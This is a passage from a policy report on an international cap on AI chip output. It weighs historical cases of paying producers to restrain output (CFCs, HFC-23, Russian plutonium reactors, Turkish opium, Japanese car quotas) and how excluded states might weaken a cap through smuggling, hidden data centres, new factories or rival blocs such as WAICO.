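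Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain group launched in December 2025, comes closest of any existing group to being a coalition that attracts members with access. Mint's *India joins US-led pact to safeguard AI supply chains from China* lists Argentina, Chile, Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union among those that joined at a summit in 2026. On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and India, also signed the San Francisco Declaration, but Taiwan did not.

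The declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces, recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" and of cooperation in enforcing each member's technology controls. It leaves the details to working groups. Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect* reports that members must also strengthen safeguards against theft and illegal transfer of sensitive AI technology, and will look into setting up economic hubs to attract investment.

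None of this requires a member to sell fewer chips to other members. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions, so it is weak evidence that Japan or South Korea would accept a cap in return for access. Pax Silica may also not rely on access alone. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), from the minor outlet Bureaucracy Times, mentions a proposed $250 million fund. In the invented market, Taiwan and South Korea together lose $24 billion a year under a cap of 3 million chips if the designer keeps the price rise. The fund would be about 1 per cent of that.

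### Washington's share of Nvidia's sales to China

The United States has shown how a powerful producing state can collect the rent for itself. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, it halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales. When President Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200 that December, the government raised its share to 25 per cent and collected it through the tariff on H200s in transit.

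The government's rules of January 2026 also limited shipments to China and Macau to half the number of chips that went to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. The government thus capped sales, charged for permission to sell and kept the money, although factories in Taiwan had made the processors. Nvidia accepted the terms because it would otherwise have sold nothing in China. In the invented market, a 25 per cent charge on a $40,000 chip would take $10,000 and still leave the producers half of their profit.

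Washington could do the same under a worldwide cap. Suppose buyers in the United States took 71 per cent of a capped output of 3 million chips at $70,000 each, and the American government kept a 25 per cent tariff on them. Buyers would not pay more than $70,000, so the seller would receive $56,000 per chip and the government $14,000. The tariff would raise about $30 billion a year, a third of the scarcity rent, before an international fund collected anything.

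The actual tariff has probably raised much less, because few chips reached China. An American official told Congress in July 2026 that only a very small quantity of H200s had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended in October, about 2 per cent of its revenue. If the tariff applied to the full price of all of them, Washington collected about $600 million. In November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

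China's reluctance is evidence against the view that access to chips will win states over. The United States offered H200 chips, but China kept most of them out because it wanted Chinese companies to use domestic processors. The H200 was a generation old, and China might have been more willing to accept the newest chips. But American rules on sales to China had changed several times in 18 months, and a government that expects them to change again has good reason to prefer its own chips, even if they are worse.

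### Who could press the United States or China

In all these cases Washington applied the pressure, and its aim was to weaken a rival. A cap would also limit the United States, and nobody is in a good position to press Washington. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could together cut off the American supply of accelerators. But their firms would lose their best customers, and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on American military protection.

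The draft agreement would not help the excluded states, because the United States and China could each veto an Executive Council finding that it had broken the rules. Other members could still act alone under Article XII, but few would dare to seize American or Chinese chips. Scher and colleagues accept that the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and other states with large economies or armed forces, will join only if the agreement suits their interests.

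The United States and China can put pressure on each other because Washington controls access to the best chips, while Beijing controls gallium and most rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. In November 2026 Washington was urging Beijing to export more rare earths and accusing it of breaking the trade truce of late 2025, according to Business Today. So far this pressure has produced deals to trade more. For example, President Trump allowed H200 sales after meeting President Xi Jinping. It has also encouraged each side to replace the other's products. Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to an estimate by the broker Bernstein cited in Hindustan Times.

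China would gain the most access from the 2025 draft, which would give Beijing a reason to sign. If China joined, its companies could probably buy Nvidia's newest chips for monitored uses, which American rules now forbid. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would give up the American lead in AI. Washington would accept that only if it considered the danger from AI greater than the loss of its lead.

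If the United States and China both signed a cap, the smaller producers would face more pressure than ASML ever has. In the quarrel over the MATCH Act, the Dutch foreign minister could go to Beijing, where the government also opposed the bill. Under a joint cap, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea would have no large power to turn to and would probably agree without payment.

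## Whether past payments to producers held output down

A producing state that accepted a cap, for money or under pressure, would have to keep to it year after year, even though each extra chip would earn more than before. No state has yet taken money to make fewer AI chips. But governments have paid, or offered to pay, producers to limit production of refrigerants, plutonium, opium and oil, and Japan once limited its car exports and kept the gains from the higher prices that followed. In one of these cases, the payments raised output.

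### The CFC plants in China and India

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 commits its members to stop making them. In 1999 the treaty's Multilateral Fund, which rich countries finance to help poorer ones comply, agreed to pay China about $150 million and India about $82 million to close all their CFC plants by 2010.

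Kelly (2004) explains in *The Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol*, an evaluation for the World Bank, that the Fund pays only the extra cost of complying with the treaty. For factories, that meant lost revenue and the cost of retiring equipment early, according to the American climate policy group C2ES (2015). Once the Fund and a government had agreed on the amount, the government could choose how to spend it. China spent some of its money on a new plant that made a substitute, HFC-134a.

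The Fund paid in yearly instalments, after auditors confirmed that the plants' production was below that year's ceiling. Both countries closed their plants before the deadline. *The Montreal Protocol*, a 2005 brochure, claims that projects the Fund completed by the end of 2004 ended more than 63,240 tonnes of production worldwide, adjusted for the damage each chemical does to ozone. That figure comes from the treaty's own partners, but the closures are not in dispute.

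The payments hastened the end of CFC production, but the industry was already shrinking and producers had other reasons to close. The Montreal Protocol allows trade sanctions, rich countries had already stopped making CFCs, and producers had other refrigerants to sell.

Some production later came back illegally. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one of these gases, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and a year later others traced much of the rise to eastern China. The treaty's technical panel, TEAP (2019), investigated and found that the gas probably came from small, unregistered producers supplying makers of insulating foam, not from the plants that had taken the Fund's money. Emissions fell again after China cracked down. A small workshop can make CFC-11, whereas advanced chip factories are hard to hide, so this kind of cheating is a smaller worry for a cap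 on chips.

The Fund later paid for a second round of closures. In 2013 it agreed to give China up to $385 million to stop making HCFCs, the chemicals that had replaced many CFCs, according to PR Newswire's *Montreal Protocol Deal with China Will Keep Eight Billion Tonnes of Greenhouse* (2013). The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found that developing countries reported producing more between 2014 and 2024 than they reported using (EIA, 2025). It put the surplus at 1.7 years of use at the level the treaty now permits. Some of the surplus may be stock or poor record-keeping, but it could supply buyers after the plants have closed.

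### Carbon credits for destroying HFC-23

Factories that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant, also produce a waste gas called HFC-23, which traps 11,700 times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations scheme, rich countries could buy credits for emission cuts in poorer countries and count them towards their own climate targets. A factory that burned a tonne of HFC-23 earned 11,700 credits.

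Buyers would pay about $140,000 for the credits from burning one tonne of HFC-23, 70 times what it cost to burn the gas, according to River Resource Hub's *Kyoto's Carbon Offsetting Moves from Tragedy to Farce*. A factory that produced 30 kilograms of HFC-23 with each tonne of refrigerant could spend $60 burning the gas and earn $4,200 in credits. Carbon Market Watch's *HFC-23 Offsets in the Context of the EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (2010) put the profit from credits at up to five times the profit from selling the refrigerant.

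The scheme's designers had foreseen the danger and limited how much of a factory's output could earn credits. EIA (2010) pointed out that several factories made exactly the eligible amount every year once they could claim credits, after previously making less or varying amounts. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found in the projects' own data that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits.

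The World Bank, which had invested in these credits, defended the method. Carbon Market Watch (2011) reports that a United Nations panel confirmed the method had major loopholes and that the scheme's board suspended it in 2010. Its overall harm is less certain, because the rules also gave some factories fewer credits than they had earned, and the two errors may have roughly cancelled out.

The limit, the inspections and the steady stream of buyers did not hold output down, because a factory had to keep running to be paid. A chip fund that bought accelerators and scrapped them would also reward production if it paid more than the chips cost to make.

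### Replacement power for Russia's plutonium reactors

By 1992 Russia had shut ten of the thirteen reactors the Soviet Union had built to make weapons plutonium. The other three, in the Siberian cities of Seversk and Zheleznogorsk, still produced up to 1.2 tonnes of plutonium a year, enough for about 300 warheads. Nearly 300,000 people relied on them for heat and electricity through winters that can reach −40 degrees, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2004), by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

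Russia promised in 1994 to close the reactors by 2000, but the agreement never took effect because Russia and the United States could not agree who would pay for replacement heat and power. They then tried to redesign the reactors to make less dangerous fuel, and the United States spent about $42.5 million on this before giving up. In 2003 the United States agreed to pay to refurbish one coal-fired plant and build another, and Russia agreed to shut the reactors as soon as those plants could heat the cities.

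American inspectors visited the reactors that Russia had already closed, measured how much plutonium the remaining three had made since 1997, and checked that it stayed in storage. Costs were harder to control. The first estimate was $466 million, and by 2004 officials feared the cost would reach $1 billion. GAO observed that Russia had little reason to hold costs down when the United States was paying for everything. The United States spent $728 million on the Zheleznogorsk plant alone, according to Interfax's *Russia closes last plutonium-producing reactor*.

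Russia also refused to reduce output in the meantime. American officials had suggested longer summer shutdowns and other steps that could have cut plutonium production by up to a quarter, but Russia rejected the main option in 2003 and asked the Americans to finish the power plants faster. In 2008 Sergey Kiriyenko, head of the Russian nuclear agency, said the last reactor would keep making plutonium if American money came late (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *Last Russian plutonium production reactor to shut down in 2009*, 2008).

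Russia stopped producing weapon-grade plutonium when the Zheleznogorsk reactor closed on 15 April 2010, two years after the two Seversk reactors, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia no longer produces weapon materials* (2010). The three reactors added about 18 tonnes of plutonium to Russia's stores between 1994 and 2009, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2009) reported. If the two governments had settled the funding in time for the original deadline, the reactors would have produced about half as much.

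### Turkey's opium poppies

An estimated 80 per cent of the illegal heroin entering the United States before 1972 came from Turkish opium, according to a 1974 resolution before the U.S. House of Representatives. In June 1971 Turkey's military-backed government announced a ban on growing poppies, and Washington pledged $35.7 million in return. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Turkey to the Department of State* records that the American ambassador had told the Turkish foreign minister this was generous "for a fraction of your farmers". Ankara had asked for about ten times as much, according to a 1976 newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's press archive.

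GAO's *Rescission of the Opium Poppy Growing Ban by Turkey* (1974) reports that the United States set aside $15 million for Turkey's lost export earnings and $20.4 million to help poppy farmers earn a living in other ways. Turkey decided to pass the $15 million on to the farmers. By May 1974, more than 61,000 farmers had received a total of $7.6 million, or about $125 each for two lost harvests. Turkey had spent only $3.2 million on new livelihoods such as wheat, sunflowers and cattle.

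On 1 July 1974 Turkey's newly elected government lifted the ban and allowed poppies in seven provinces, three more than before the ban. It cited hardship among farmers, a world shortage of medical opium, and the fact that an unelected government had imposed the ban. One Turkish official told GAO that the real reason was domestic politics, because elections were coming and the government had kept few of its other promises. In another report GAO concluded that the failure to find farmers new income had been instrumental in the decision. The United States had also undermined its own case by supporting an increase in India's medicinal opium while Turkey's ban was in force, according to GAO's *If the United States Is to Develop an Effective International Narcotics Control* (1975).

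The ban stopped Turkish production for a time, but other growers replaced the lost supply. By 1977, when GAO published *Opium Eradication Efforts in Mexico*, the Drug Enforcement Administration was naming Mexico as the source of 89 per cent of the heroin in the United States.

Turkey then found a cheaper way to control its crop. Licensed farmers now sell whole dried poppy heads to the state, and a factory extracts the drug, so farmers never hold much opium. Officials can also check whether heads have gone missing, according to Eurasianet's *Turkey Postcard*. Transform Drug Policy Foundation's *Opium Poppy* reports that the system employs more than 350 officials and costs about $6 million a year. The 1976 newspaper report put first-year export earnings from the heads at about $41 million, more than the whole American grant.

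### Ecuador's offer to leave oil in the ground

Yasuní National Park in the Ecuadorian Amazon lies above the ITT oil fields, which hold about 846 million barrels. In 2007 President Rafael Correa offered to leave the oil there if other countries paid at least $3.6 billion, half of what Ecuador would have earned, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity. That was about $4.25 a barrel. Ecuador and the United Nations Development Programme opened a trust fund for the money in August 2010.

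By the time Correa gave up in August 2013, donors had committed $52.2 million and deposited only $10.2 million, according to figures the UN agency gave Climate Home News. PBS reported that Ecuador had raised about $336 million, but such totals included debt relief and pledges. Germany, for instance, offered $50 million in technical help for the park, not for the oil fields. Even $336 million was less than a tenth of what Correa had asked for, and the United States, China and Japan gave nothing.

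Donors had reasons to hesitate. Some were unsure what would happen to their money if the scheme collapsed, and the state oil company was already developing a neighbouring block while the offer stood, according to Amazon Watch, which campaigns for the rainforest. Ecuador began pumping ITT oil in 2016. In a 2023 referendum, about 59 per cent of voters chose to stop the drilling, when no one was offering payment.

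### Japanese cars

In 1981, after American carmakers had lost billions of dollars and Congress had threatened to restrict imports, Japan agreed to limit its car exports to the United States. The limit was 1.68 million cars a year at first, 1.85 million from 1984 and 2.3 million from 1985 (Bureau of Labor Statistics 2007). Japan's government divided the total among its carmakers and was to check exports monthly so that no firm rushed its cars out early (Congressional Research Service 1980, updated later).

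Washington neither paid for the limit on Japanese cars nor collected revenue from it, and Japan received the scarcity rent through higher prices. McElroy, Creamer and Workman (1985), in *A Review of Recent Developments in the U.S. Automobile Industry*, estimated for the American trade commission that the limit raised the price of a Japanese car by $185 in 1981 and $1,300 in 1984. American carmakers raised their prices too, and the total cost to American buyers was $15.7 billion over four years. Crandall (1987), in *The Effects of U.S. Trade Protection for Autos and Steel*, estimated a larger 1984 increase, about $2,400 a car, largely because he allowed for the strong dollar, which should have made Japanese cars cheaper.

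The exporters largely kept to the limit. In most years from 1981 to 1986 imports were within about 1 per cent of it, and in 1985, the worst year, they exceeded it by 4 per cent. *Voluntary Export Restraints on Automobiles* (Levinsohn, Berry and Pakes, 1999) gives these figures, and a lecture handout from Hitotsubashi University reproduces them. McElroy and colleagues estimate that Americans might have bought another million Japanese cars in 1984 without the limit.

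Japanese carmakers adapted to the limit in two ways that matter for chips. They sent better cars, because the limit was on the number of cars, not their value. The average price of a Japanese car rose by $2,900 between 1980 and 1985, and Macmillan's *Prices of Japanese Car Imports*, from an economics textbook, attributes $1,650 of that to heavier, wider and more powerful cars and $1,100 to rent. At 2.3 million cars, that rent came to about $2.5 billion a year. The carmakers also built factories in America, where the limit did not apply. By 1985 Honda was making more than 150,000 cars a year in Ohio and Nissan had opened a plant in Tennessee, and Toyota, Mazda and Mitsubishi followed, according to Levinsohn's *Carwars* (1997). By 1987 Crandall considered the limit largely irrelevant, partly because of those factories and partly because the dollar had fallen.

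A similar limit on steel worked much worse than the one on cars, because nearly all the cars came from one country. More than twenty countries exported steel in bulk, and perhaps another twenty or thirty could export more when Washington restrained the others.

### When payment reduced output

Five things could explain why some of these schemes worked: a baseline fixed in the past, payment only after inspectors confirmed the cut, plants that inspectors could count, few sellers, and payers who kept paying. The table compares the six cases on these points and on what the payments actually rewarded.

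| Case | Baseline | What earned the money | What inspectors had to watch | Did payment continue? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC plants | Past production | Confirmed closure | Known plants in two countries | Yes | Ended, with some illegal production later |
| HFC-23 credits | Past production | Burning a waste gas | Known factories | Yes, until 2010 | Rose to the limit |
| Plutonium reactors | None needed | Closure, once new power plants worked | Three reactors | Yes, with delays | Ended in 2010 |
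| Poppies | Past legal sales | Not planting | About 89,000 farms | Partly | Stopped, then resumed |
| Yasuní oil | Estimated reserves | Not drilling | One group of fields | Barely began | Drilling went ahead |
| Japanese cars | Negotiated number | Selling fewer cars at higher prices | One country's exports | Yes, through the price | Stayed near the limit |

The HFC-23 scheme met all five conditions but failed because its payments rewarded production. The Yasuní offer was to leave oil in the ground in return for payment, and it had only one seller, but the payers were unreliable. Turkey's payments reached most of the farmers, but the amounts were small, and a new government did not feel bound by its predecessor's promise. That could happen in any democracy. Taiwanese politicians could one day campaign against a chip contract, as Turkish politicians did against the poppy ban.

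The car limits and the Montreal contracts kept payments going in different ways. Car buyers paid automatically because every purchase included the higher price. The Multilateral Fund depends on governments, but 49 industrialised countries had contributed about $2 billion by 2005, and the treaty's panel was still working out the Fund's next round of contributions in May 2026 (TEAP (2026)). A levy on chips would be closer to the car limits than to the Yasuní trust fund, because the money would come from sales rather than donors.

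### Factories that also make other chips

Two or three plants make most AI chips, fewer than the Fund had to audit in China, so they are easy to count. But a leading chip factory also makes processors for phones and laptops, whereas a CFC plant made CFCs. Closing the factory would cut off phone and laptop makers too, so a fund would have to pay it to make fewer AI chips.

A fair payment would depend on what the foundry could earn from its idle lines. In the invented market, the foundry loses $15 billion a year when a cap of 3 million chips halves its accelerator output. If it could use the idle lines for phone chips and earn $2,000 for each accelerator it no longer made, its real loss would be $9 billion. Auditors would have to estimate that loss every year, and the foundry would have an incentive to claim that there was little demand for its phone chips.

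Inspectors would also need to check chips at a stage of production where they can recognise an accelerator. Turkey solved a similar problem by moving its checks from thousands of farms to the state factory that turns poppy heads into a drug. For chips, that stage could be advanced packaging, when high-bandwidth memory is added. Designers could respond by making processors without that memory, which would fall just outside the definition, much as carmakers adapted to quotas that counted vehicles.

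### Chips that improve every year

A tonne of CFC-11 did the same damage in 2010 as in 1999, so the Fund could pay producers an agreed price to stop making it. But an accelerator made two years from now will have much more computing power than one made today. If computing power per chip doubles every two years, a cap of 3 million chips, half of uncapped output, would in two years allow as much new computing power as the uncapped industry produces now.

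The parties could limit total computing power instead of the number of chips. Under the same assumption, they would have to cut output to 1.5 million chips after two years to keep computing power at the same level. The foundry would then be making 4.5 million fewer chips than before the cap, and its loss would be $22.5 billion a year instead of $15 billion, so a contract would need either a rising payment or regular renegotiation. Renegotiation is possible, since the Multilateral Fund's committee amended its contracts with China and India, but each round would give producers another chance to hold out for more.

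### Building before the baseline

Payments for not producing give firms a reason to expand before their output is measured. Steel exporters increased their shipments to the United States in 1984, when they expected American quotas to reflect recent market shares. Imports rose from 17 million tons to 26 million in a year, and their share of the American market rose from 20.5 to 26.4 per cent. Crandall had no doubt that the coming quotas caused the surge, although the strong dollar had been pulling in imports for several years.

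Something similar may be happening now under the Montreal Protocol. In 2024 the United Arab Emirates used more HFCs, the refrigerants that replaced CFCs and HCFCs, than any other developing member except China, and over 20 per cent more than India and Brazil combined, according to EIA (2026). The treaty will set the Emirates' limit partly from its use between 2024 and 2026, so each extra tonne used in those years raises the limit. EIA does not give a cause for the high use, and a hot, fast-growing country has other reasons to buy refrigerants.

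The incentive for chipmakers would be stronger. If a fund promised to pay foundries $5,000 a year for each chip they could make in 2028 but agreed not to, a new $2 billion line able to make 100,000 chips a year would earn $500 million a year standing idle and pay for itself in four years. The fund would be paying for factories that nobody would otherwise have built, and those factories would be ready if the agreement collapsed.

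A baseline can also encourage useful behaviour. In 1971 Turkey announced that it would base farmers' compensation on how much opium they had sold legally to the state, so sales to smugglers would not count. Officials then collected the highest share of the crop ever, according to the State Department's *Airgram A-4489 From the Department of State*, although the state had also raised its prices and begun paying in cash. Paying chipmakers based on the past sales they had declared to inspectors would likewise reward them for keeping honest records.

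The safest baseline would be a year that had already passed before anyone proposed the payment. But China and the United States would lose from it, because it would fix China's share while Huawei's output was still small, and America's before Washington had moved much chipmaking home. Both governments would press for a later year, and either could use its veto under the 2025 draft to get one.

### Which cases transfer poorly

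Paid closure seems to have worked in Russia, but Russia had little use for the plutonium. Its government had stopped buying it from Seversk in 1993, according to Fox News, and was spending about $40 million a year to keep the last reactor running. Russia wanted the reactor's heat, which the United States could replace with a coal plant. Taiwan wants the chip industry itself, for the income and as a silicon shield, and no one can build it a replacement.

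Yasuní is evidence about donors more than producers, because nobody paid Ecuador enough to find out whether it would have kept its side of the bargain for decades. The HFC-23 case concerns a waste gas that factories could burn for almost nothing, whereas chipmakers would be giving up a product that earns $20,000 a unit. Turkey's trouble with control is not a reason to expect the same in Taiwan, because Turkey had tens of thousands of small farms in rough country where inspectors could hardly travel.

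The Montreal contracts resemble a chip contract most closely, with few producers, audited plants and payment in stages. Their value as evidence is limited because they involved much less money. China's second contract was worth at most $385 million in total, while Taiwan and South Korea would together lose $24 billion a year in the invented market. CFC producers could also switch to substitutes that did the same job, whereas a chip cap is meant to prevent anyone from making a substitute.

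The car limits are the closest comparison in terms of money, since producers kept billions of dollars a year in rent without any fund, and they kept to the limit while it was profitable. But Japan limited only its sales to the United States and could still make as many cars as it liked for other markets. It also accepted the limit to avoid a slightly lower one of 1.6 million cars, which Congress was ready to impose by law.

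## Whether excluded states can weaken a cap

Some people who want to share the benefits of AI hope that doing so will win other states' cooperation on safety. On this view, paying excluded states would also serve the governments that want a cap. If Bolivia could seriously weaken the cap, those governments would have a reason to pay Bolivia even if they rejected its moral claims. An excluded state might weaken the cap by hiding or reselling chips, building its own chip factories, joining a rival group of states, or refusing to accept the agreement as legitimate.

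### Hidden data centres and resold chips

A hidden cluster in an excluded state would defeat the main purpose of the 2025 draft's cap, which is to stop any state from gathering enough chips to race to superintelligence. It would do this even though it would add nothing to the world's stock of chips, since inspectors would already have counted its chips at the factory.

Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might deal with a few uncooperative states. But enough untracked chips in those states could make tracking infeasible. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as do Scher and colleagues.

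In three months, about 320 H100 chips could exceed the draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations per training run if 40 per cent of their speed went into useful work. Each H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at a precision that developers commonly use for training. At $40,000 each, the chips would cost about $13 million, which most governments could afford. The resulting model would fall short of the leading open models of 2025, so one such breach would do little harm.

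The danger grows as training methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest of those rates, work that takes 320 chips today would take about 12 after three years, fewer than the 16 H100s that the draft would let anyone keep unmonitored. The draft would restrict AI research to slow this progress, but Barnett warns that researchers could move to states that refuse to cooperate. If the restrictions failed, almost every state could train AI in secret, and the parties to a cap would need the cooperation of far more governments than they do now.

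For the moment, states that make no chips need American permission to host many of them. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, describes one example. Both of Kazakhstan's national supercomputers run on Nvidia H200s, and the first started late because the government was waiting for an American export licence. Kazakhstan now plans a $10 billion site with 100,000 Nvidia chips in the coal-mining city of Ekibastuz. Even if those chips were no faster than H100s, they would make up about 0.5 per cent of the world's AI computing power in May 2026 and could pass the draft's training limit in seven hours. But the government expects the site to draw 186 megawatts in 2027, which would make it hard to hide, and Washington could block delivery of the chips.

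Smuggled chips are harder to track because they leave no formal records. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The median is nearly 5 per cent of a capped output of 3 million. A cap would make smuggling more tempting by raising the price of every chip.

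Paying governments would only partly prevent smuggling, because private traders do much of it and would not receive the money. A payment could still buy customs inspections and prosecutions that a poor government has no other reason to fund.

### Factories outside the cap

Of the four means, only new factories would raise the world's supply of chips above the cap. A cap would also make new factories easier to justify. Suppose a newcomer spends $60,000 to make a chip that established firms make for $20,000. At the uncapped price of $40,000, it would lose $20,000 on each sale. Under a cap of 3 million chips, the price is $70,000 and the newcomer earns up to $10,000 a chip.

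If newcomers outside the agreement made 500,000 chips a year, the price would fall to $65,000. World output would be 2.5 million chips below its uncapped level instead of 3 million, so newcomers would undo a sixth of the cut, a share within the range economists estimate for carbon leakage. The levy would raise $75 billion instead of $90 billion. Each chip made outside the cap would cost the fund $30,000, so the parties could afford to pay a state a substantial amount not to make it.

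No excluded state is close to having such a chip to withhold. India's most ambitious chip plant, which Tata is building at Dholera in Gujarat, is for processes of 28 nanometres and older, several generations behind those used for AI chips. Barnett notes that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature. China has spent more on developing advanced chips than any excluded state could, but Huawei is still far behind Nvidia.

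A cap that lasted for decades would be more vulnerable, particularly if China stayed outside it and sold chipmaking machines to other outsiders. The United States and its partners, including India, are also working against concentrated chip production. According to Tulsa Today, they call for "diversified and trusted supply chains" in the San Francisco Declaration, and for building trusted capabilities across the participants. Barnett wants production to stay concentrated because a few factories are easy to monitor. If the declaration succeeds, there will be more chip-producing states to pay.

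### China's organisation and the American coalition

An excluded state could also turn to China, which founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai, in July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the 29 states that signed the founding agreement. By November WAICO had 38 founding members, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (Cao and Sun, 2026), a report for China's state news agency. China was the first to ratify. No member of the G7 or the European Union signed in July, according to *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* in The Business Times.

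President Xi Jinping made developing countries a further offer in September, at the New Delhi summit of BRICS, a group of 11 emerging economies. He proposed an "open-source zone for artificial intelligence" led by China, according to Euronews' *China's Xi Jinping proposes BRICS 'open-source AI zone'* (2026). Chinese companies already release models that anyone can download and run. The Indian Express' *China wants to create a BRICS open-source AI ecosystem* reports that Xi also promised help with building and using language models, and proposed a shared cloud platform. In July he had announced 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, or roughly seven people a year for each of about 150 countries.

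The other BRICS members did not take up the plan. Their joint declaration mentions neither the open-source community nor the cloud platform. According to ETV Bharat's *Xi Jinping Pushes Open Source AI Plan At BRICS Summit In Delhi* (2026), the omission suggests that members including India and the United Arab Emirates have doubts. China takes over the BRICS chair in 2027 and could propose the plan again.

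In August, Reuters reported that the US State Department had drafted a letter telling partners not to join both sides in the AI race. The letter was meant for the 35 states that had signed an American "AI Opportunity Statement" in June. The Straits Times' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, which carried the Reuters report, quotes the draft: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The officials wrote that membership of Pax Silica was incompatible with membership of groups with conflicting expectations, but they did not name China. Reuters could not find out when the letter would be sent or whether its wording would change, and the State Department would not comment on leaked documents.

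Kazakhstan prompted the letter. It joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO three weeks later, and in late October it was still the only state known to belong to both. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Washington cares because Kazakhstan has large reserves of the minerals that advanced chips need. The Americans were drafting a threat of exclusion from a non-binding group, not an offer of money. According to RUSI, Kazakhstan joined both because it needs technology from both powers and wants a say in the rules.

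Joining China's group would not give an excluded state many chips. Kazakhstan gets its chips from the United States, and China cannot make enough for itself. Chinese AI models may also become harder to get, since Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to some of the leading ones, according to The Straits Times. A state that joined today would mainly gain software, training and diplomatic support.

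The threat to change sides also depends on where China stands. If China signed the cap, as the 2025 draft requires, it would be enforcing the limit and would have no reason to help others escape it. If China refused, the cap would lack one of the two governments it most needs, and paying Bolivia would not fix that. Neither power is moving towards a cap. President Trump rejected calls to slow AI development the same weekend Xi made his offer, according to Hsiao's *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (2026). In November China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*, but WAICO's purpose is cooperation, and the invitation did not mention chip limits.

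### Refusing to accept the agreement

Governments that think a rule unfair may ignore it, vote against it or decline to punish others who break it. The United States already faces complaints that Pax Silica is unfair, although the group has not limited anyone's output. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in China's Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle". *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*, in the Tehran Times, reports that an Iranian official at WAICO's first summit demanded fair, affordable and non-discriminatory access to computing power for all countries. Both sources are hostile and have a stake in the dispute. In the Philippines, tens of thousands of people have protested against a proposed Pax Silica technology hub, according to Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact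 In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*, but they were objecting to a project on their own land rather than to being priced out of chips.

Nuclear diplomacy suggests how much damage states can do by rejecting a rule. Many states without nuclear weapons thought the nuclear powers had broken their promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to work towards disarmament. In 2017, 122 of them adopted a separate treaty banning the weapons. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it, and their arsenals did not shrink because of it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty survived, and few governments stopped obeying it. Resentment of a chip cap would probably also do its harm slowly, by making inspectors less welcome and giving a larger state an excuse to leave.

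### How China and India joined the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, is the best evidence that paying poorer states can serve the interests of richer ones. It gave developing countries ten extra years to cut CFCs if they used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year. China and India still refused to join, arguing that rich countries had caused the damage and should pay for the substitutes.

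Their refusal mattered because both countries could make CFCs and expected to sell many more refrigerators. If their combined population of about two billion had used 0.3 kilograms per person a year, they would have consumed 600,000 tonnes, more than half of what the world used in 1986.

In London in June 1990, the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. They promised $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. They also wrote into the treaty that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on receiving the money and technology. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and the Fund later paid both countries to close their CFC plants. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

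The treaty's trade restrictions were also an inducement to join. Members had agreed to ban CFC imports from non-members from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. Taiwan, which could not join, cut its use anyway, largely to protect its trade. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett attributes the treaty's success to the combination of trade restrictions and payments. It is hard to separate their effects, but the trade rules were already in the 1987 text, and China and India joined only after members promised money. This suggests the payments changed their decision, or at least its timing.

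Few excluded states resemble China and India in 1990, which had working CFC plants and markets that could undo other countries' cuts. Bolivia, for example, has neither for AI chips. China became the Fund's largest recipient, but the Fund also helped many small countries that had never made CFCs. It paid for government ozone offices and for training refrigerator repairers, which cost far less than closing factories.

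### Nuclear technology in return for restraint

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. The nuclear powers also promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

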